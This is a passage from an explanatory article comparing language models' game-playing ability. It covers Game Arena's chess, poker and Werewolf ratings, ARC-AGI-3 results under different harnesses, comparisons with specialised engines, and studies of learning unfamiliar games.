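A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, rising to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead, with a draw counting as half a win. Federations adjust ratings as new results come in, but Game Arena takes all the results at once and finds the ratings that make those results most likely.

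The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so the researchers fix the scale by giving the weakest model a rating of 0. A model rated 1,325 is therefore 1,325 points above the weakest model in the tournament, but it may be much better or much worse than a person rated 1,325 at a chess club.

### Chess

Eleven models each played 40 games of chess against every other model, playing White in half of them. On each turn, the harness gave the model the current position in standard notation and a record of all the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. If the model proposed an illegal move, the harness reported only that the move was illegal. After four failed attempts, the model lost the game.

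Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325 points (95% confidence interval 1217 to 1428). Gemini 3 Flash had 1297, too close to tell which of the two is stronger. OpenAI's o3 had 1009 points and GPT-5.2 had 933. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models scored between 122 and 236, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last. Under the rating formula, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 90% against GPT-5.2 and lose to DeepSeek V3.2 less than once in a thousand games.

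To find out where the weaker models fell behind, the researchers used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The models were roughly level in the opening, but from the middle of the game the chances of DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models fell steadily. Some of this decline would happen between any two unequal players, because both start from the same position and small mistakes add up.

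A model has to retry when its move is illegal or badly formatted. The best-performing Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, whichever model it was playing. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five per game, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings helped the weaker models through the early moves. These models seem to have had trouble reading unfamiliar positions, not remembering them, because the harness supplies the full position on every turn. A common error was to leave the king in check.

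All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence when they could choose their own opening. In a second tournament, each game began from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking was the same except that the two Gemini models swapped places. The order therefore doesn't depend on the Sicilian. But each set opening was only one move per side, and chess books cover all of them well beyond that point, so starting from them hardly reduces the benefit of memorised openings. Newly invented games reduce it more.

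### Poker

In chess, both players see the whole board. Kelly explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf because real decisions are rarely based on complete information.

The poker tournament used two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each deal, one player must put in a small bet and the other a bet twice as large, called the big blind. The usual measure of success is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. A player who is 932 big blinds ahead after 2,000 hands scores +46.6.

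Luck can hide a difference in skill, so the tournament used duplicate dealing, in which every deal is played twice with the seats and cards swapped. Suppose model A holds two aces against model B's two kings and wins 40 big blinds. When B gets the aces, it wins only 25. Both models have had the better cards once, and A is 15 big blinds ahead because it played the two hands better. Some luck remains, because the two versions of a hand diverge as soon as the players act differently.

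Each of the 45 pairs of models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. They played in blocks of 100 hands, and each model could read the full history of earlier hands in the block, including its opponent's cards. Human players rarely see cards that an opponent has folded, so this rule makes it easier to learn an opponent's habits. The models were prompted to start from a strategy that no opponent could exploit and to depart from it when they noticed a weakness in their opponent's play.

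GPT-5.2 won with +46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and came out ahead of all nine opponents. Gemini 3 Pro, the chess champion, played very cautiously and lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands. When its opponent raised, it folded its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that it folded many hands that poker solvers, programs that compute near-optimal strategies, routinely play. This is their closest comparison with a solver. Professional players helped write the prompt, but neither they nor a solver played in the tournament.

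GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Always folding loses at most 75, because the player gives up half a big blind per hand in one seat and a whole one in the other.

Every chip that one model loses goes to another, so GPT-5 mini's heavy losses raised the other nine models' scores by an average of about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands each. xAI's Grok 4 came third with +27.1. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its ranking therefore depends heavily on which other models were in the tournament, unlike GPT-5.2's.

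### Werewolf

Werewolf is a party game about lying. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six are the village, including a seer and a doctor. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the seer learns one player's role, and the doctor protects somebody. During the day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

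In trial games where Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, the village won 73% of the time under the standard rules. Those rules allowed the seer to reveal its role immediately and have the doctor protect it every night. After the researchers barred the doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row and made other changes, the village's win rate fell to 57%.

A raw win rate would still favour models that happened to get easier roles. The scoring therefore compares two models only in the same role. If v(m, r) is the share of games that model m wins in role r, then the difference between models a and b is

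v(a, r) − v(b, r)

If one model wins 60% of its games as the seer and another wins 52%, the first leads by 8 percentage points in that role, regardless of how often each played it. The final rating is a weighted average of these differences, with weights found by solving an imaginary game in which one player picks the role that best separates two models. Roles in which all the models do about equally well therefore count for less.

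Over about 31,500 games of Werewolf between eight models, Gemini 3 Pro did best and GPT-5 mini did worst. The gap between them was a modest 151 points on an Elo scale calculated from the same games, which gives Gemini 3 Pro an expected score of about 70%. In chess it led GPT-5 mini by 800 points, for an expected score of about 99%. The gap may be smaller in Werewolf because even a strong player needs teammates and has only one vote.

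| | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (rating by role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
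| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The two Gemini 3 models came sixth and eighth out of ten in the published poker results, although an early article, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, had reported that they led every ranking. The models' rankings in chess and poker are barely related, with a rank correlation of about 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order in both games and 0 no relation. The correlation between chess and Werewolf is about 0.62. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they are a reason not to treat a chess rating as a measure of general strategic ability.

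### Ten games and 39 models

In November 2026, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues published *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, a follow-up covering many more models and games. It reports 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The follow-up kept chess and poker, dropped Werewolf, and added games including checkers, Dots and Boxes, a bargaining game with private valuations, and a word game similar to Codenames.

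Having every pair of models play equally often would have been expensive, so a program stopped scheduling matches between two models once it was clear which was better. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96% of their allotted games, and pairs at least 500 points apart used about 15%. When the researchers replayed a complete chess tournament with this method, it used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and produced nearly the same ranking. They had no complete tournament to check the method against in the other games.

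The overall ranking gives each game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. The zero point differs from the one on the chess scale because the researchers anchored the overall scale to the average of 15 models from an earlier round.

Gemini 4 Carbon was a strong player but expensive, costing about 28 cents per turn after adjusting for differences between the games. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 2.4 cents per turn and scored 278.

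A model's rank can still differ widely between games, which the overall rating doesn't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 6th of 39 in chess and last of 28 in poker. Claude Opus 5 was 6th in checkers but only 26th in chess, although both are board games with no hidden information. Even Gemini 4 Carbon, which won at both chess and checkers, came last in one of the ten games. Among the 28 models that played both chess and poker, the correlation between their ranks in the two games was about 0.34, higher than in the first tournament but still weak. The overall rating is based on the assumption that one strength per model can summarise all ten games.

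Part of the variation may come from how much a model reasons each turn. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first round of the study. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every board game except chess, and wrote about two to three times as much reasoning per turn in the games it won. GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it wrote about twice as much as Opus 5. It isn't clear whether the extra reasoning caused the wins. Across all the models, longer reasoning is a poor guide to strength. In chess, Gemini 4 Argon came fifth with about 3,000 tokens per turn, while Grok 4.7 came 19th with about 30,000.

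The follow-up shows that rating gaps between models do not always carry over from one tournament to another. In chess, Gemini 3 Flash led o3 by 288 points in the first tournament and 284 in the second, but GPT-5 mini's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew from 336 points to 542. Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest model in the second tournament, and a rating is hard to estimate for a model that loses nearly all its games. The researchers had also updated the harness for some models. Plomecka and colleagues accept that all their ratings depend on which models and games they included.

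Adding players that don't change can reduce this dependence. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) does this for ten modern board games, including Splendor and 7 Wonders. It ranks 12 language models in three-player matches, then has each of three conventional game-playing algorithms play identical matches against pairs of models.

### Chess engines and grandmasters

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe a way to place their models on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess programs, by playing them against Stockfish at several reduced skill levels. They warn that this is less reliable for models much weaker or stronger than those versions of Stockfish. CCRL ratings are based on games between programs, so they aren't the same as human ratings. The leaderboard in their paper uses the tournament's own scale.

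*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses games against engines to estimate language models' ratings on the scale of Lichess, a popular chess website. The estimates are 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. New players on Lichess start at 1500, so both models are far better than a casual player. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% of the points against that grandmaster.

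Some newer models are stronger. In the follow-up's chess ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon was 333 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 514 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding these leads to those models' Lichess estimates would put it at roughly 2530 to 2580, enough to score about a quarter of the points against the median grandmaster at blitz. This estimate is crude, because the two studies may have used different prompts and settings, and a lead over other language models may not hold against people. Still, it suggests that the best general-purpose model of late 2026 plays chess very well but is weaker than most grandmasters.

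Specialised programs are far stronger. AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using a very large number of specialised chips. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (David Silver and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. By then, leading engines had been much stronger than the best human players for about a decade. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, and Stockfish about 60 million. Gemini 4 Carbon writes about 16,000 tokens per turn, which is too few to mention as many positions as AlphaZero examined in one second.

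Strong chess doesn't require search during the game. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves in positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish had used search to produce those evaluations, but the network scores each legal move without calculating any replies, then plays the one with the highest score. It has 270 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current language models, and it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, above the median grandmaster. Since a transformer can learn to play this well, the lower ratings of general-purpose models probably have more to do with their training than with the type of network.

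### Poker professionals and Stratego

Libratus was the first program to beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker. It worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game by playing against itself, then refined it during each hand. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm report that Libratus beat four specialists over 120,000 hands by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

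GPT-5.2's winning margin in Game Arena was more than three times Libratus's, but this doesn't make it the better player. Libratus played some of the best players in the world, whereas GPT-5.2 played other language models, one of which did worse than it would have by always folding. Players in the Libratus match also began each hand with 200 big blinds, compared with 100 in Game Arena. Plomecka and colleagues' poker ranking, which GPT-6 Astra leads, also covers only language models, so neither it nor Game Arena shows how a current model would do against a professional or Libratus.

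Stratego was difficult for programs for longer. Each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the other side, so a player must consider far more possibilities than in a hand of poker. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, describes a program that plays far better than the top human players. It combines self-play with search during the game, and training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

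### Language models trained for one game

Language models can also specialise in chess. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a chess network with 240 million. The chess network plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, but it can't explain its moves. The first version of QUEEN that could both play and explain moves had a rating of 1782, so access to the chess network's internal calculations was not enough for QUEEN to match its play.

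The researchers then had the model analyse the positions that would follow its most promising moves, combine those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and train on the result. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating was 2697, close to the median grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that the frontier models are roughly a thousand times its size. QUEEN relies on the attached network, so it is poor evidence that language models can work out chess by themselves, but it does show how much the right training can add.

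In Go, the gap between general-purpose and specialised systems was even wider. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) gave models the moves of 1,000 unfinished games and asked for the next one. An answer counted as correct if KataGo, a strong Go engine, listed it among its candidate moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 34% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 18%, and a small network that imitates human beginners 67%. The language models date from early 2025. They had to reconstruct the board from a long list of moves, so the test partly measures how well they keep track of the stones.

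Ma and colleagues also trained their own models on 10 million positions analysed by KataGo and on ordinary reasoning examples in mathematics and programming. They then used the type of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI used for R1, giving higher rewards for moves that KataGo ranked higher. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model reached 88%. The researchers describe this result as comparable to professional players, based mainly on matches against programs that imitate players of different ranks. Matches against professionals would be stronger evidence.

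Even a very small model can benefit from this kind of training if the game is simple. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small board game. Before training, the model forfeited 121 of 160 games by making illegal or unreadable moves. Afterwards it forfeited none of 154 and drew all 16 of its games against one of the cheaper, faster frontier models. However, only 77% of its moves in completed games were the best available, and it still lost 84 games to stronger frontier models that had no special training for the game.

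## Unfamiliar games, with people as the yardstick

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess and poker, so a good result in either game may come partly from recall. Recall helps much less in a newly invented game, where the player has to work out how the game behaves and then plan. People can also take the test on nearly the same terms, because neither they nor the model has played the game before.

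Julian Togelius, a longtime researcher of game-playing programs, and his colleagues argue that language models almost always fail at games they have not seen. The most direct test of that claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

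The designers used only ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as gravity or the difference between inside and outside, and left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. They also tested the games for overlap, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

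Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. The foundation prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the people tested solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

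The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If the middle player among those who completed a level took h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Reasoning between actions is free. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do, it scores 10%.

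People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, so the average participant would score below 100%, perhaps far below in a game that only two people finished. Agents must stop once they have used five times the baseline on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible because a success that slow would earn at most 4%, but an agent stopped on the second level also loses its chance at all the later ones.

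### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, according to the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. An agent would average 0.5% if it finished only the first of five levels at the human pace in one game out of 13, and no levels in the other 12. The later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

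Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra got this score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where a model's only memory is the notes it chooses to carry forward. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, recording where objects were, which cell to click for each control, and which actions to take in what order. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

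### One model in two harnesses

On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra, using a different harness called the Provider Adapter. This harness relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the record when it grows too long. The table shows Astra's scores and the total cost of each run, rounded to the nearest $100.

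| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

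Both harnesses use the same model, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter is specific to these games. The 36-point gap at maximum effort therefore seems to show how much Astra loses when it has to rebuild its understanding from its own notes before every move. The effort setting hardly matters when Astra keeps its earlier reasoning, but more effort mostly helps when it has only its notes. The exception is that Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain.

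*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, correctly points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. But the title overstates the harness's role, since Astra still scored about twice as much as Opus 5 with ARC Prize's own harness. The article is more convincing on how the press used the numbers. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

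The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. When models are compared with people, the Provider Adapter is fairer. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so it is closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize now reports results for both.

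In March, the foundation had refused to use harnesses for its official scores, because hand-built ones didn't carry over to new games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the most general ideas from such work would end up inside the companies' own systems. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves looks like one of these ideas.

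With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That description is fair, and even modest, by the benchmark's own measure, but it does not account for cost. The run cost about $315 per game, while participants received about $13 per game attempted and $5 for each one they solved.

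### Does the claim about unseen games still hold?

In March, Togelius and colleagues' claim described the results almost perfectly. By September it no longer did, at least for the best model, Astra, which completed nearly all of the foundation's hidden test games.

The one serious reply from the claim's defenders is that each game may be new to the model even though the type of game isn't. A company could generate many similar puzzles from the public examples and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. There is no such evidence about Astra. The hidden games also differ from the public ones by design, so training on similar games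 would help less, but it could still account for part of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 also covers a narrow range of games. ARC Prize points out that they are small and have predictable outcomes and definite goals. Astra's scores can't be used to predict how it would do in a new video game that runs in real time or takes 40 hours to finish. The claim may still be right about games like that, but it is wrong as a general statement about language models.

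### Planning or seeing

The reason earlier models did so badly is also disputed. The foundation argued in March that reading the grid was not the problem, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same kind of input when it had the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on the record of the game, which may have made the grid much easier to read.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. In the text versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, no longer needed more steps than people. This suggests that much of its trouble was with seeing the puzzle. The evidence is limited because some of the puzzles are spatial and don't translate exactly into text, and because the comparison uses only the best human play and the best Gemini run on levels they completed.

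*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. Its agent, SARBLOH, writes search programs in Python and then carries out many moves at once. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in 8.2 hours, typically using 77% as many actions as people needed. In a second run, where the agent was given a briefing and a map, it typically used 68% as many. The agent clearly plans well on levels it understands, but these ratios exclude the levels it never cleared (40 in the first run), where planning may have been part of the problem. The results are also from the public games, which ARC Prize excludes from official scores because designers can study them in advance.

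### How much practice each kind of system needs

Reinforcement-learning and search-based systems have also played these games. The foundation held a preview competition in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It trained a small neural network during play, using reinforcement learning, to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those first. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71%. It built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another.

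Neither program was a language model, and both needed far more practice than a person. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the competition allowed eight hours in total for the three hidden games, at up to ten actions per second. That allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, which would be 320 times as many as a person used if they finished a game in 300. The preview ranked programs mainly by levels completed, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.50% that Opus 4.6 achieved under the later rules. Those rules would have stopped both programs early if they explored as widely as the preview allowed.

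| | Practice with the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | One attempt, 30 minutes at most | At least two of ten finish each game |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | One attempt, about half as many actions as people | 98.4% to 99.9% at high effort or above |
| StochasticGoose, reinforcement learning | Up to 96,000 actions | 18 levels in the preview |
| Blind Squirrel, graph search | Up to 96,000 actions | 6.71% in the preview |
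| AlphaZero, chess | About 44 million games | Far stronger than any person |

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even once it could finish the games. Brute-force search still does, but ARC Prize found that frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it in about as many actions as people.

The table counts only practice with the game. StochasticGoose's network had to learn from its own moves how each game responds, whereas Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text and an adult participant had decades of experience with objects and puzzles. On the evidence of this benchmark, a language model can now learn a small new game from as little play as a person needs, although it still needs more total experience than a person.

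### Getting better with repeated play

An ARC-AGI-3 attempt is a single session, but people also improve from one game to the next. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of learning in people and language agents. The human participants were 32 master's and doctoral students, who each played at least 11 full games and reported no recent experience with the game they played.

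The three games were Four in a Row, in which players drop pieces into a vertical grid; Othello6, which is Othello on a 6×6 board; and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, these come with rules, and the first two are well known. The researchers chose them because each has an obvious move that is often a mistake. Beginners at Othello, for instance, like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

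A solver or search program scored every legal move, and the researchers converted the scores into shares P that add up to 1. They then averaged

P(move played) − P(obvious move)

over a player's decisions. The result rises as the player finds better moves than the obvious one. A second measure looked only at positions where the obvious move was clearly bad and counted how often the player improved on it.

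The typical player improved on these measures within the first ten games. All 12 people who played Four in a Row agreed with the solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. If their skill hadn't changed, the chance of all 12 doing this would be about 1 in 4,000. In CircleCat, all nine players got better at closing off the cat's escape routes. But players didn't win much more often in any of the games. The median win rate against the computer rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and stayed at 0% in Othello6 and 20% in CircleCat.

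The four language agents, CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank, each keep some record of past attempts, such as written rules, strategies or reflections, and consult it in later ones. Their play sometimes improved, but the gains didn't last. None of them won any of its final ten attempts at any of the three games.

The agents' notes were often sensible, but they didn't always follow them. Before one game of CircleCat, CEL wrote that it should seal openings shared by several escape routes, but it waited until the cat was next to the edge, and lost. It then made its notes about a tenth longer and lost the next game in much the same way. In Four in a Row, after dozens of games, it misjudged the position and wrongly announced that its move would win. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learn the vocabulary of strategy more readily than the procedures needed to apply it.

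This fits what happened to Astra in the Standard harness, where it also had to work from notes and did much worse than when it kept its reasoning. But the study is weak evidence about current models. The paper doesn't name the language model behind the agents, and it gives the number of games as 128 in one place and 75 per game in another. It also leaves out agents trained on these games by reinforcement learning, because they learn through far longer practice.

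### When the rules are given

An agent that fails at ARC-AGI-3 may have failed to find the rules, or may have found them and used them badly. Two studies remove the first possibility by giving agents the rules, but neither includes human players.

The first uses general game playing, a type of competition in which a program receives a game's formal rules at the start and must play without special preparation. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether four models could apply the rules of 35 such games correctly, but not whether they could play to win. The table shows the percentage of answers that were completely right, averaged over the games.

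| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one given move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List of all legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| State after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Same, names replaced by random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Same, names replaced by unrelated words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
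| Five legal moves of its own and the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

The best model correctly predicted the effect of a single move 95.6% of the time. It got five moves in a row right 73.4% of the time, somewhat less than the 80% or so that its single-move accuracy would imply. Finding every legal move was harder. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro updated the board correctly 85% of the time but listed all the legal moves only 15% of the time. Some of the errors were only in punctuation. In one game, it repeatedly got the facts right but misplaced the brackets.

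GPT-OSS lost four fifths of its correct answers when names were disguised. Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of disguised names mild, which reasonably describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's result with random strings but not GPT-OSS's loss. Unrelated real words did more harm than random strings, the opposite of o1-preview's results in Mystery Blocksworld.

Familiarity can also mislead a model when the names are ordinary. The rules of a farming game didn't say that a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold, though common sense would suggest it. The models applied the missing rule anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it identified the omission. In an unfamiliar game, this habit of filling in what seems sensible could lead an agent to plan around rules the game doesn't have.

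### Generated card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can play well once they know the rules. Its program invents two-player betting games with hidden cards. In one example, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. After the betting, the players may have to choose at the same time between pressing, holding and bluffing. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, with a bonus for a pair of jacks and a penalty for each king. No model could have memorised a strategy for this game, though general knowledge of poker would help.

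The researchers kept 2,000 of 12,351 generated games, mostly by discarding those that were too long, too one-sided or badly formed. They then picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. As in Game Arena's poker tournament, each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats.

GPT-6 Astra finished first with an average margin of +0.72 chips per game, but its lead over GPT-5.4 (+0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both +0.63) was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The gap between strong and weak models was widest in games where the best action depends on what happens later in the deal. This is some evidence that the stronger models plan ahead better.

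For an absolute standard, the researchers calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Five frontier models broke even against these strategies, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. Against an equilibrium opponent, 99.1% of Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative.

Breaking even against an equilibrium player is weak evidence of skill. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, and a player who always picks rock will break even against it on average but lose every time to an opponent who notices. The strongest models in GENSTRAT also tend to give the same answer every time where an equilibrium player would vary. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, assuming the models play the equilibrium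 in all their other decisions. The hardest games were too large to solve, so it isn't clear how close the models come to perfect play in them.

The ranking carried over well to new games. Strengths predicted from the original 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results in ten newly generated ones, and 0.95 with the combined results of six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. In Game Arena, by contrast, a model's rank in chess barely predicted its rank in poker. GENSTRAT's games all come from the same software, which may make them more alike than chess and poker are. The models in GENSTRAT also range more widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank.

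These results are further evidence against the claim that language models fail at unseen games, at least when they are told the rules. The models were weaker at working out an opponent's strategy. In one experiment, they played fixed programs in five of the solved games. When the prompt described the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 exploited it almost perfectly. Without the description, it achieved 81% of the possible improvement over the worst response, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each match lasted only one deal, so the models had almost no chance to learn how the program played, and a person would have had the same difficulty.

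## Long tasks and agents at work

Paid work often takes hours or days, while most of the games in the previous section take minutes. An agent doing such work has to keep track of its goal, notice when something has gone wrong and change its plan. Researchers have studied this with timed software tasks and simulated businesses, and a few companies have described agents doing real work for them.

This evidence can show whether agents are useful over long periods. It is weaker evidence about planning, because an agent may succeed because it already knows the software or because a tool or supervisor catches its mistakes. Many of the reports also come from companies that build or use the agents.

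### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this measure on the grounds that agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

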